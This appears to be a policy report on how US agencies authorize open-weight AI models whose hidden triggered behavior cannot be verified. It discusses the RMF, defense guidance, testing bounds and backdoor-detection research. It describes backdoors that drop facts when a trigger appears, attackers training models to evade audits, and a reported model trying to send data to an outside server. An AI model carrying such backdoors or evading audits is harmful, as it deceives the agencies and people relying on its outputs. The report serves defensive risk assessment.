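# Risk acceptance and authorization to operate for AI models whose hidden behavior cannot be verified

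## What an authorization to operate is, and why model weights strain it

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal decision to let a computer system run and explicitly accept the remaining risk. US federal agencies need one before any information system goes live. The practice developed for servers, databases and ordinary software, whose weaknesses assessors can usually find and write down. Agencies now have to apply it to AI models as well.

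Suppose an agency wants an AI model to summarize its case files. Its engineers have downloaded a model from a foreign developer and plan to run it on the agency's own servers, so that no files leave the building. An audit team has scanned the download for malicious code, tested the model with several thousand questions and found nothing wrong. The team has also reported, correctly, that it cannot rule out harmful behavior triggered by an input it did not try. An official must now grant, limit or refuse the authorization. The authorization process gives that official a sound way to decide only if each part of the process has what it needs to work.

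### Where the practice comes from

The legal basis for an authorization to operate is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2014. The act requires agencies to run an information security program that follows standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as Carroll (2026) explains in *Outpaced*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, implements the statute through Circular A-130 (2016). The circular requires agencies to adopt a risk management framework, designate senior officials to authorize systems, and complete an initial authorization before a system becomes operational. That authorization must rest on "a determination of, and explicit acceptance of, the risk" to the agency,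 individuals, other organizations and the nation.

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as Special Publication 800-37, sets out the Risk Management Framework (RMF) that the circular makes mandatory. Companies may use it voluntarily, and it applies to national security systems only with the approval of the officials who set policy for them. One aim of the 2018 revision was to bring supply chain risk into the framework, including untrustworthy suppliers, tampering and the insertion of malicious code.

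In the January 2026 OMB memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) restated that each agency head is ultimately responsible for the security of the software and hardware on the agency's network, and also wrote that agencies must rely on producers to make their products secure. The memorandum ended a government-wide rule that agencies collect attestations of secure development from software producers, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Each agency now has to decide more for itself what to ask of a supplier.

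An ATO also covers only one system used for one mission. Carroll writes that agencies judge how people, processes and technology work together in that system, rather than certifying the technology in isolation, and that the same software currently needs a separate authorization for a different mission. The official in the example therefore has to decide whether this system may run with these users and these case files, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe in general.

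### The seven steps

NIST divides the RMF into seven steps. An agency that wanted to put up a web server for benefit applications would go through them roughly as follows.

1. Prepare. The agency assigns people to carry out the framework, which NIST (2024), in a quick-start guide, lists as a foundational task. It also settles a strategy for how much risk it will tolerate.
2. Categorize. Staff rate the harm that would follow if outsiders read the data, if someone altered it, or if the service went down. According to *An introduction to ATOs*, a federal guide for people who run government websites, the highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system: low, moderate or high.
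3. Select. Staff choose the system's controls from NIST's catalog, Special Publication 800-53. A control is a safeguard that the system must have, such as access limits or logging, and a higher impact level brings a longer list.
4. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place and document how they did it.
5. Assess. Assessors check that the controls exist, operate as intended and produce the desired result. They gather proof such as scan results, screenshots and written policies, and they may hire a specialist to try to break in.
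6. Authorize. A senior official, the authorizing official, decides whether the risk of running the system is acceptable.
7. Monitor. Staff keep watching the controls and the risks for as long as the system runs, and significant changes go back for approval.

The assessment also produces a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which lists the system's known weaknesses with the fix, the date and the person responsible for each. The web guide places the POA&M after the signature, but according to NIST's FAQ on the Authorize step, it has been part of the Assess step since the 2018 revision, so that the official sees it before deciding. The POA&M goes into the authorization package with a summary, the security and privacy plan and the assessment reports.

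The official accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. According to NIST, the purpose of this step is accountability, as it requires one identifiable senior person to determine whether that risk is acceptable. The web guide goes further and calls that person "personally liable", but this wording is informal. OMB defines the authorizing official as someone with the authority to "assume responsibility" for the system's operation at an acceptable level of risk.

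Carroll, one of many critics of the process, describes it as slow, duplicative and prone to "compliance theater", because few assessors understand the newest software, the threats to it, the mission and the RMF itself. She found no baseline data on how long authorizations take, so she relies on public documents and practitioners' accounts. Most criticism of the process concerns delay and scarce expertise, which better staffing or tools could ease. Hidden behavior in an AI model is a different problem, because even a fast, expert assessment might not establish whether the model has any, which is what the official most needs to know.

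### Ways of responding to a risk

The terms for responding to a risk come from NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (Special Publication 800-39, 2011), which lists five: accept, avoid, mitigate, share and transfer. To see how they differ, suppose an agency server runs software with a published flaw, and the vendor's patch would break an old application that the agency still needs.

The agency can accept the risk and leave the server as it is, perhaps because the machine holds only public brochures and few people can reach it. NIST gives the example of a data center in the northeastern United States whose owner does nothing about earthquakes because major ones are rare there. NIST also allows agencies to accept moderate or high risk for a compelling need, such as giving very sensitive information to first responders to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

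Avoiding the risk means removing the activity that creates it. Here the agency would switch the server off and retire the old application. To mitigate the risk, it would install the patch and repair the application, or put the server behind a firewall and log every connection.

Sharing moves part of the responsibility to another organization, usually one better able to handle it. For example, a hosting company might take over patching by contract while the agency stays responsible for the data. Transfer moves the entire liability or responsibility, and insurance is the standard example. NIST warns that transfer reduces neither the likelihood of a harmful event nor the damage it does. It adds that public bodies generally cannot use insurance to transfer risk, because legislation or policy usually fixes their liability.

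Agencies often combine these responses. FedVTE, a federal training course, notes that an organization may accept a risk after another measure has reduced it to an acceptable level. Some acceptance is unavoidable because, according to NIST, some residual risk remains whatever the agency decides. The choice also affects the paperwork, since OMB has agencies use the POA&M for identified weaknesses "not associated with accepted risks". A flaw the agency plans to patch in March therefore goes on the POA&M, while the official's acceptance covers one it has decided not to fix.

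### What an agency gets when it downloads a model

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. The model's behavior comes from billions of these numbers acting together, rather than from rules that someone wrote.

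An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, though the training data is usually not released. Unlike the source code of open-source software, the weights contain no instructions that a programmer can read, so a reviewer who went through them number by number would learn almost nothing about what the model does.

An agency with the weights on its own machines can still inspect a good deal, and much more than a customer who reaches a model only through a vendor's online service. It can check that the file matches the one the developer published and that no executable code came with it. It can read the short program that runs the weights. It can also run the model offline on any input, as many times as it likes, and record what happens inside the network while the model produces an answer. But the agency normally cannot see what text went into training or who chose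 it, and no known method translates the weights into an account of what the model will do on every input.

This leaves a gap in what NIST calls assurance, the grounds for confidence that a system's security features work. NIST lists several kinds of evidence for it: the developers' methods, design documents and source code analysis, independent tests, and the record of flaws and incidents in use. For a downloaded model, the agency has only the evidence about development that the developer chose to publish. Source code analysis covers the small program but not the weights. Before launch, the agency therefore relies heavily on testing, supplemented by other users' experience.

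Concealed conditional behavior is particularly hard to detect by testing. It is harmful behavior that a model shows only when a particular input or circumstance, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a phrase, a date, a topic or a combination of these. The agency's summarizer, for instance, could summarize every file accurately except those that mention a certain company, where it would leave out whatever reflects badly on the company. If someone planted the behavior deliberately, it is a backdoor, but training could in principle also produce it by accident. When the trigger is absent, the model's outputs can look just like those of a harmless model. A tester who does not know the trigger has to find it among more possible inputs than anyone could try.

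A model is unverifiable if no available test can show that it lacks concealed conditional behavior. The term describes the state of the evidence and does not imply wrongdoing. It can apply to a harmless model or to one from a domestic developer, although an agency may have other reasons to trust some developers more than others.

Programmers have also hidden backdoors in conventional software, and no review of millions of lines of code is complete. This is a reason not to treat models as wholly outside the practice of authorization. But once investigators suspect a piece of conventional software, they can trace its behavior to particular lines, explain what those lines do and remove them. With model weights, they can do each of these only partially, at best.

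### What the practice takes for granted

In the tasks they prescribe, NIST and OMB implicitly assume that assessors can find, describe and rate a weakness, that engineers can fix or contain it, and that the organization can assign it to a risk owner, who is accountable for it and for accepting what remains of it. NIST has agencies determine risk from the likelihood that "known threats exploit known vulnerabilities" and the resulting harm. A POA&M entry needs an identified weakness, a remedy and a responsible person.

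| Assumption | Unpatched server | Unverifiable model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can find the weakness | A scanner matches the installed version against published flaws | In doubt: a clean result fits a harmless model and also a model whose trigger nobody tried |
| Someone can describe it | The vendor's notice gives the affected versions and the effect | In doubt: assessors can name the type of behavior, but neither the trigger nor the effect |
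| Someone can rate it | Reports of attacks suggest a likelihood, and the data on the server suggests the impact | In doubt, above all for likelihood; the impact depends partly on what the model can reach |
| Someone can fix or contain it | The patch removes the flaw, or a firewall shields it | A fix is in doubt, since nobody knows what to remove; containment remains possible to some degree |
| Someone can own it | An engineer gets a deadline, and the official accepts the rest | Possible in form, though it is less clear what the owner has accepted |

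Assessors may not find the weaknesses in an unverifiable model. They cannot describe a weakness they have not found, and without a description they have little basis for rating it. Containment and ownership are less affected, because an agency can restrict a system, and an official can sign for it, without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. It remains an open question how far an authorization can rely on containment and ownership when finding and rating fail.

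NIST foresaw part of the problem. In the 2011 document, it warns that uncertainty is a particular concern with advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and patient attackers, because little is known about them and their past behavior may not predict what they do next. It also describes a case where inspection is weak. Employees take laptops to high-risk countries, where someone might tamper with them. The agency can issue clean laptops that never connect to its network afterwards, remove the hard drives and have the laptops run from discs, or examine each returning laptop in detail before it reconnects. NIST rates examination as the least effective of the three because agencies have a limited ability to detect malware inserted into hardware, firmware or software. However, it rates examination as the best option for the mission because travelers keep all their usual applications and data.

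An agency with an unverifiable model faces a similar trade-off between usefulness and protection that does not depend on detection. The traveler's agency could hand out a clean machine instead, but this agency has no clean substitute. Unless it can train its own model or get one backed by much better evidence, it has to choose between the model it cannot verify and no model.

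## Where a model fits in the authorization package

If the agency goes ahead with the model, its staff have to fit a file of numbers into an authorization package meant for whole systems. The Defense Department explains how to do this in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), now in its second version. The guide is advice rather than policy, and each defense organization chooses which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible for its system. The binding rules are in the department's instruction *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), which allows defense organizations to operate only systems with a current ATO. Its cybersecurity requirements apply to all technology regardless of how the department acquired it, so a model that anyone can download for free is not exempt.

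### The host system gets the authorization

The guide divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, which is the hosting environment that supplies computing power, storage, networking and security monitoring. Only the infrastructure layer needs an ATO. The model goes through Assess Only, the department's route for components that do not get their own authorization. Staff work out which cybersecurity requirements apply to the component, assess it against them and add the results to the package of the system that will contain it. The authorization boundary, which marks everything that one authorization covers, includes both the hosting environment and the model.

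Authorizing a component only as part of a system makes sense for most components. The harm a PDF reader can do, for example, depends on whether its machine holds public brochures or personnel records. The same is partly true of model weights, which do nothing until a program runs them and can process only what the host supplies. The arrangement fits less well when what the system produces depends mostly on one component. In the case-file system, the server mainly moves text to and from the model, and the model's output determines what readers of a summary learn. The server could meet every requirement while a hidden trigger caused the model to drop facts from the summaries.

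If the case files sit outside the boundary, in a database with its own authorization, the guide calls for an interconnection security agreement, a signed document that sets out how the two systems connect and which controls protect them. One reason the department gives is that network defenders could otherwise mistake the AI system's activity for an attack. Defenders could also ignore harmful activity by an unverifiable model because they expect heavy traffic from that machine. An agreement that names the records the system may request makes this less likely.

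### From download to signature

Suppose the agency with the case files is a defense office and its server is new. One team takes the server through the seven steps of the RMF while another handles the model. The model team stores the download in a secure model catalog, compares the file with the version the developer published, scans the accompanying software and tests the model. Under the guide, the team should provide the model's source, training background, scan results, cybersecurity test results, and acquisition and change records. It also recommends an impact level. All of this goes into the server's package, which a security control assessor reviews before the authorizing official makes the final decision.

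The guide sets no pass mark for the model. The department writes that there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to what evidence is sufficient, and it advises the technical team to ask the official what each checkpoint has to establish. That early conversation is useful for an unverifiable model because the office could agree at the outset that no test result will count as proof that the model has no hidden conditional behavior, and plan the rest of the system on that basis.

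If the server already has an ATO, adding a model to it typically requires no new authorization, according to the guide. The cybersecurity team must still make sure that the model will not introduce unacceptable risk, and the authorizing official makes the final decision on whether the system needs a new authorization. The guide states that a change in the system's risk posture should lead to one.

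This condition is hard to apply to an unverifiable model, and the guide allows two readings. Under the first, a clean assessment means the risk posture hasn't changed, although such a model can pass whether or not it has a backdoor. Under the second, stricter reading, replacing a keyword search tool with a model whose behavior nobody can fully check changes the risk posture, whatever the tests found. The stricter reading fits the purpose of an authorization better, because the official who authorized the server with its old search tool never accepted this uncertainty.

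### The use of the model sets the impact level

Staff categorize a system under a federal standard, FIPS 199, by rating the adverse effect that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could have. They rate a limited effect as low, a serious one as moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one as high.

Defense systems use CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems. Under it, staff keep the three ratings separate when they select controls, rather than applying the highest rating to the whole system, so a system can be high for integrity and only moderate for availability. According to the guide, the Defense Department has required all its organizations to use CNSSI 1253 controls since October 2023, even for systems that are not national security systems.

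The exact impact ratings of an AI system depend on its function in the mission, its effect on the mission and the information it handles, not on who trained the model. The same weights file could be used in a low-impact system that summarizes public brochures and in a high-impact system that summarizes files naming informants. Two systems that did the same job would get the same impact level, even if one used a model from a trusted developer and the other used a model from a distrusted developer.

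Staff should take integrity as seriously as confidentiality in the case-file system. They might focus on confidentiality because the agency chose a local model to keep its files in the building. But if the model leaves incriminating facts out of a summary, an investigator may drop a case that deserved attention, even though no data has escaped.

Categorization works well for unverifiable models because staff can rate the harm a failure would cause without knowing how likely the failure is or what would trigger it. They need to consider what the model produces as well as what it reads. A model can combine harmless details from many files into one sensitive paragraph, and the guide tells staff to consider the risks of aggregating information. It also recommends that they review the system's outputs, at least at every reauthorization, to see whether the impact level should change. The authorizing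 official decides whether to change it.

The origin of the training data can still play a small part. According to the guide, documents on the data's source and reliability help staff categorize the resulting system. The office has few such documents for its downloaded model, so it has to categorize the system by its use alone. It must address doubts about the developer through the system's controls, mainly its supply chain controls.

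### What the controls prove about a weights file

The guide lists well over a hundred controls and control enhancements for models in the development stage alone. Many of them protect the model from outsiders by covering accounts, logs, encryption and access. The model can inherit some of these protections from its host. A package can therefore look reassuring because it satisfies many controls, even though few of them concern what the model will do. For the download, the guide lists integrity checks, code review, supply chain controls and a software bill of materials.

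**Integrity checks (SI-7).** Files are commonly checked with a hash, a short string computed from the whole file. Changing even one of the billions of numbers in a weights file produces a different hash, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. The office compares the hash of its download with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, provided that an attacker could not also replace the published hash. The office can repeat the check every month to detect tampering with its copy.

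A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but not how the model behaves. If the developer trained a backdoor into the model, the backdoor is part of the published file and the hash will still match. A digital signature has the same limit, since it shows who signed the file but not whether its contents are safe. Checking the hash also becomes less useful once the office modifies the model. Teams often compress a model to run on smaller hardware or train it further on their own documents, and either step changes the hash. The office then needs to record the changes and compute a new hash.

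**Code review (SA-11(1)).** This enhancement, titled "Static Code Analysis", calls for examining code without running it. It works on the program that loads and runs the weights. It can also catch dangerous code in the download, because some model file formats can carry instructions that the computer executes when someone opens the file. A clean result supports the claim that opening the model will not infect the server, but it does not show how the model will respond to a particular case file. The enhancement is also part of a control on developer testing, and an office that downloaded the model without a contract cannot require anyone to do that testing.

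**Supply chain (SR-8).** The guide cites SR-8, "Notification Agreements", as an example of a supply chain control. In these agreements, a supplier promises to tell the customer about events such as a compromise in its supply chain. This would be useful if the developer later discovered that an outsider had poisoned its training data. But the agreement proves nothing about the weights the agency downloaded, and a developer that had planted a backdoor would have no reason to report it. For many open-weight models, the agency has no agreement with the developer at all.

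Other controls in the guide's tables come closer to the agency's concern, especially SR-4, "Provenance", which the guide assigns to models. A provenance record can show who published the file, where the office obtained it and who has handled it since. It may also show that the model is a modified version of an older one, whose developer may have disclosed just as little about its training.

A **software bill of materials (SBOM)** lists the components in a piece of software. For the case-file system, it would name the program that runs the weights and the libraries that program uses, with their versions. When a researcher publishes a flaw in one of those libraries, staff can check whether the system is affected. The weights would probably take up a single line. Their behavior was shaped by the training data, which an SBOM could list only if the developer had disclosed it. The guide mentions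 a more relevant document, the data card, which describes how a dataset was collected, processed, used and secured. The office can have one only if the developer wrote and published it.

The guide ties its SBOM advice to M-22-18, the OMB memorandum that contained the attestation rule. OMB has since rescinded that memorandum, as the law firm Wiley reports in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Agencies may still ask for SBOMs, according to SecurityWeek. If an agency's contract for a cloud platform requires an SBOM, Vought advises the agency to specify one for the environment that actually runs the service.

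The guide also lists SI-10(3), "Predictable Behavior", for models in use. It concerns how a system responds to invalid input, such as letters typed into a date field, so it does not address concealed behavior that is triggered by a valid sentence.

### When the developer has not disclosed the training

In a table of threats, the Defense Department's guide describes attackers who alter training data to embed a vulnerability that "may not be easily detectable" and that a trigger activates later. Such a vulnerability is a backdoor as this report uses the term. The countermeasures are to secure the training environment, choose datasets carefully and monitor the training. An organization that trains its own model can do all of these, but an agency that downloads a model cannot, because the training was over before the agency was involved.

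For threats from suppliers, the guide mainly recommends setting standards and identifying trustworthy sources and vendors. It also says defense organizations should hold suppliers to the same security standards they follow themselves, which is hard to do without a contract. Because trust in the supply chain is not enough, the guide also recommends tests in an environment that resembles real operations. These tests can reveal more than a laboratory questionnaire, but they cannot cover every input.

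In the guide, the department writes that transparency in development and training allows authorizing officials to accept the risks of AI systems, because the resulting evidence helps them understand a system's capabilities, its risks and the steps taken to harden it. The developer of the office's model has disclosed almost nothing about how it was trained. The official can still learn a good deal about the model's capabilities from tests, and the office knows what it did to harden its own server. But the official lacks evidence about how someone could have put concealed behavior into the model and whether anyone did.

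If the developer published all its training data and a full record of the training process, an official would have better grounds for confidence but still could not verify the model. Reviewers could look for suspicious sources and odd repeated phrases, and if someone later reported a trigger, they could search the data for it. With enough money, another laboratory could repeat the training and compare the results. However, the data may run to trillions of words, reviewers often would not know what to look for, and a dishonest developer could leave out the incriminating part.

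The premise also does not imply that officials must refuse a model whose training is undisclosed. An official could accept one on other grounds, for instance because the system has access to very little and the mission needs it. The guide allows organizations to adapt their controls and record the deviations in the security plan, but it warns that this does not entitle them to "accept unmanageable risks". The office cannot manage the risk from an unverifiable model if managing it means finding and removing its cause, but it may be able to if limiting the damage is enough. The second reading seems more natural because organizations regularly live with threats that they cannot remove.

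In that case, the package should state the grounds for accepting the risk. Where the guide asks for the model's training background, the office should write that the developer has not disclosed it, and should not offer scan results as a substitute. The ordinary process will not require the office to state these grounds. When a scan produces a serious finding that staff cannot fix, the guide requires the official to either refuse authorization or justify deployment in the POA&M, but a clean scan produces no finding to trigger that rule.

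### The civilian route

Civilian agencies use the same RMF, but Assess Only is a Defense Department procedure. A civilian agency would treat the model as a component of its system, and adding a model to a running system would normally be a significant change that needs approval. The practical result is similar because the official still authorizes the system rather than the model.

The difference is greater when the agency uses a commercial cloud. Cloud services for federal agencies go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which requires providers to implement the controls in SP 800-53, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes. If the agency rents cloud machines and uploads the weights itself, the provider's authorization covers the machines, and the agency has to assess the model. If the provider offers the model as part of an authorized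 service, the agency can draw on that service's existing assessment, but its assessors would have had no better way than the agency to rule out concealed behavior unless the provider had nonpublic information about the model's training. In both cases, the agency must still decide for itself whether to use the system.

A FedRAMP authorization only partly carries over to defense work. The Defense Department considers it equivalent to its own Impact Level 2, which covers public information. For nonpublic information, such as the office's case files, the provider must add controls known as FedRAMP+, which bring the service to Impact Level 4. These levels concern what data a cloud may hold, so a higher level does not mean that anyone has examined a model's behavior more closely.

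NIST has also drafted SP 800-239, a publication on AI data center security, with comments due by September 25, 2026. Mondaq reports that it covers access, management, computation and storage, and divides responsibility among operators, users and model owners. Better data center security would make a model harder to steal or alter, but it would not help an agency that suspects the model it received was harmful from the start.

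### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is working on overlays that could narrow the gap between the general control catalog and AI. An overlay adapts the catalog to a particular technology by selecting controls, changing their settings or adding explanations. In its August 2025 concept paper, NIST argued that AI has risks "distinct from traditional software", particularly in model integrity, training data security and misuse, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). Yet NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes managing AI risk with methods similar to those for any type of software. Both statements can be true of access control, but they are harder to reconcile for hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions, because the usual methods depend on code that someone can read.

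In January 2026, NIST followed the concept paper with an annotated outline, *Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems*, for discussion at a workshop. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. It assumes a moderate-impact system whose owner has already implemented the standard controls for that level. NIST proposes to include SI-7, provenance (SR-4) and component authenticity (SR-11), but the outline gives only their titles.

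The outline does address models from outside suppliers. NIST assumes that the methods for threat modeling and vulnerability analysis are consistent whether the agency trains the model within its own authorization boundary, another group in the organization trains it, or a vendor delivers it as a product. It assumes the same about quality metrics, which may include acceptable levels of trust in the training data. This is a reasonable standard to aim for, since a vendor's model can do as much damage as an agency's own, but an agency cannot meet it when the vendor does not disclose how it trained the model. Staff cannot measure their trust in data they have never seen, and the outline does not explain what they should do instead.

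The schedule has slipped. NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft for public comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for the overview and the predictive AI volume to April to June 2026. Volumes on generative AI, AI developers and AI agents were to follow, and NIST planned to finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. As of its October 20, 2026 update, the project page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists the concept paper and the outline but no full draft.

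The new title follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The project's abbreviation changed from COSAiS to COSIS, but NIST did not change its earlier publications.

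The case-file summarizer would fall under the generative AI volume, so an agency that wants to authorize it now has to adapt the general catalog on its own. NIST says that even the finished overlays will be optional. They could still add controls that SP 800-53 lacks, because NIST has invited reviewers to propose them. One such control could require a record of what assessors could not establish about a model, next to the list of checks it passed.

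## What testing can and cannot show about a model's hidden behavior

Before the official can decide, an assessor must gather evidence that the system works as intended. Tests can establish an upper limit on how often the case-file summarizer fails on ordinary files, but not on inputs that an adversary chooses. Current detection tools only partly make up for this.

### How an assessor gathers evidence

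SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing controls, gives assessors three methods: examine, interview and test. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on the guide, says assessors can apply these methods to documents such as policies and designs, safeguards in hardware and software, activities such as backups, and people. For an ordinary server, an assessor might read the backup policy, ask the administrator how she restores a lost file, and watch her restore one. A document or a remark in an interview often shows the assessor where to test.

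When the model's weights have been downloaded, the assessor can examine the developer's documents, the program that runs the model and the hash of the weights file. The assessor can also use tools that look for unusual patterns in the weights.

Interviews yield the least because nobody who trained the model is available to answer questions. The assessor can still talk to the agency's engineers and to other organizations that use the model, but loses the usual source of hints about where to look.

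The assessment relies mostly on testing. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 53A-C-TEST*, a page on a compliance reference site, paraphrases this method as exercising an object under specified conditions and comparing its actual behavior with the expected behavior. Both parts are hard to apply to a summarizer. The assessor can specify only conditions that someone has thought of. The expected behavior is also vague, because two good summaries of the same file can leave out different facts, whereas a login page should always reject a wrong password.

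### What 10,000 clean answers show

Suppose the assessor draws 10,000 case files at random, has the model summarize each one, and finds no bad summaries. A simple calculation gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with this result.

If a model fails on a share p of files, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the assessor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

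For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%, or three files in 10,000. If the office summarizes 50,000 files a year, the result is still compatible with up to 15 bad summaries in that time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

The rule is useful because it requires no knowledge of how the model works or who trained it. But it holds only if the test files resemble the files the model will process in use. If the assessor drew the test files from last year's fraud cases, the bound does not apply to this year's export-control cases. The tests also have to be independent. Running 2,000 files five times each produces 10,000 summaries, but it covers far fewer situations than 10,000 different files would.

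The assessor must also be able to recognize a failure. Someone would have to compare each summary with the whole file to notice a missing incriminating payment, and nobody will do that 10,000 times with full attention. If the reviewers, human or automated, catch only half of the bad summaries, the bound doubles to 0.06%. The test gives no bound for any kind of omission they never catch.

A test of this size can easily miss rare behavior. In October 2026, for example, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a short test string to a server in Beijing during a security test. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, Cohere saw this behavior in fewer than one in 100,000 of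 the model's actions. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts in that time.

If a model failed in one of every 100,000 actions, an assessor who observed 10,000 comparable actions would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The resulting upper bound of 0.03% would be correct but 30 times the actual rate. A failure rate that low may be acceptable for bad summaries, which each affect one file, but it is less reassuring for attempts to send data out of the building, where one success could be serious.

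### Why the bound does not cover a chosen trigger

The 3/n bound describes an average over inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, but an adversary chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose a backdoor responds to one particular sequence of three tokens (the words or word fragments into which a language model divides text). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible sequences. Testing all of them at a thousand per second would take about 32,000 years.

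An ordinary test file of 1,000 tokens contains 998 sequences of three consecutive tokens, so 10,000 such files contain up to about 10 million, or one in 100 million of all possible three-token sequences. With a million files, the office would tighten its bound on ordinary failures to 0.0003%, but it would still have tried at most one in a million of the possible sequences.

Most of these sequences are gibberish, so testers can concentrate on plausible phrases, such as the names of companies, politicians or weapons. This makes the search much more efficient if the trigger is guessable, but whoever chose it also knows which phrases are obvious and can avoid them. A list of phrases would also miss a trigger that is a date. Triggers can be longer than three tokens, and there are 10^20 possible sequences of four.

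The model could therefore almost never fail on ordinary files and still fail every time the trigger appears. This matters for the case-file system because outsiders write much of the text it reads. A suspect who knew the trigger could put it in an email that later became part of the file, and the trigger's rarity in other people's files would then offer no protection.

The bound is still useful in the authorization package as evidence about accidental failures on ordinary work. The assessor should state how the office drew the test files and that the figure does not cover inputs an adversary selects. Without that caveat, an official could easily read "below 0.03%" as the probability that the model has a backdoor, which the calculation does not estimate.

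### What detection tools have achieved

Since testers cannot try every input, researchers look for signs of a backdoor that they can detect without knowing its trigger. Some methods check individual answers while the model is in use, and others examine the model before anyone uses it.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) uses a method called Groundedness Drift to check individual answers from classifiers, models that assign a label such as "toxic" or "sports". The auditor cannot see the weights or the training data, but can ask the model for a label and a short explanation, and has 256 clean examples from the task. The method measures how much of the explanation's wording comes from the input. When a trigger rather than the content determines the label, the explanation often has less to do with the text. The auditor sends an answer to human review if its explanation is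 less grounded than nearly all the explanations for clean examples with the same label.

Liu and Zou tested this on two language models with 7 billion parameters each, using five datasets and four known families of attack. Without the audit, the attacks almost always worked. With it, at most 2% of the attacks got through in 37 of the 40 combinations. In the worst case, one type of attack on news topics succeeded half the time. The audit was set to flag about 5% of clean inputs and flagged at most 3.7%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, an office with 50,000 files a year would have to review 1,500 harmless answers, which might be manageable.

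The audit performed much worse when the attacker anticipated it. In a separate test on news topics, Liu and Zou trained one of the models to give plausible explanations for the attacker's labels. Even when they allowed 10% false alarms, 69–92% of the attacks got through. A more elaborate audit, which also requires the model to quote its evidence and checks whether that evidence supports the label, reduced this to 46–63%. Allowing 20% false alarms reduced it only to 43–51%. Liu and Zou conclude that the method can help decide what humans should review but cannot serve as an automatic barrier. The method also works better for systems that label case files than for systems that summarize them, because a summary has no single label to explain.

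Examining the model itself before deployment would be more useful for an authorization decision. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner built for this purpose. The scanner has full access to the weights, as does an agency that has downloaded the model. It searches for possible triggers, measures activity inside the network and inspects the outputs. It can also compare the model with a trusted earlier version, but does not need one.

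Tanveer ran the scanner on 22 model files, five of which had a backdoor. The scanner classified four of the five as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also classified all 17 clean files as suspicious, so no file received a verdict that would support accepting it. A verdict of "backdoored" would be a strong reason to reject a model, since no clean file received it. A verdict of "suspicious" would be nearly useless, because 17 of the 18 files that received it were clean.

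The sample is also small. The scanner called none of the 17 clean files "backdoored", but by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 16%. Its four detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate from about 28% to over 99%. Tanveer calls the 22 files a development cohort, so the scanner may do worse on models that weren't used to develop it. He presents it as a tool for deciding what to investigate further and does not claim that it can clear a model for use.

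In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft instead try to extract and reconstruct the trigger itself. Liu and Zou describe this work as complementary to theirs, because it addresses whether a model is compromised rather than whether to accept a particular answer. They place BAIT, a 2025 scanner that tries to work out the attacker's intended output, in the same group. Trigger recovery is useful to an assessor because they can check a recovered phrase by entering it into the model and observing the result. The office can then record the trigger and its effect. If the tool recovers nothing, though, the model may be clean or may contain a trigger that the method cannot find.

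Detection rates from this kind of research depend on which backdoors the researchers used. They usually plant them with known methods, so that they can tell which models are compromised. An agency does not know whether its adversary used one of those methods, and Liu and Zou's results show how much performance can fall when the attacker prepares for the test. Testing also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and others showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, in some kinds of model an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

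Scanning is still useful because many attackers may be careless or use old methods, and an agency would be negligent to miss a backdoor that an available tool could find. A clean scan can also justify lowering the estimated probability of a backdoor, by an amount that depends on the scanner's error rates. The assessor should therefore report which tool the office used, which kinds of backdoor the tool's developers tested it on, and how often it flagged clean models.

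### What CAISI has measured in Chinese models

Few agencies have the staff to do this work, so many would look for a government evaluation of the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. It covered performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

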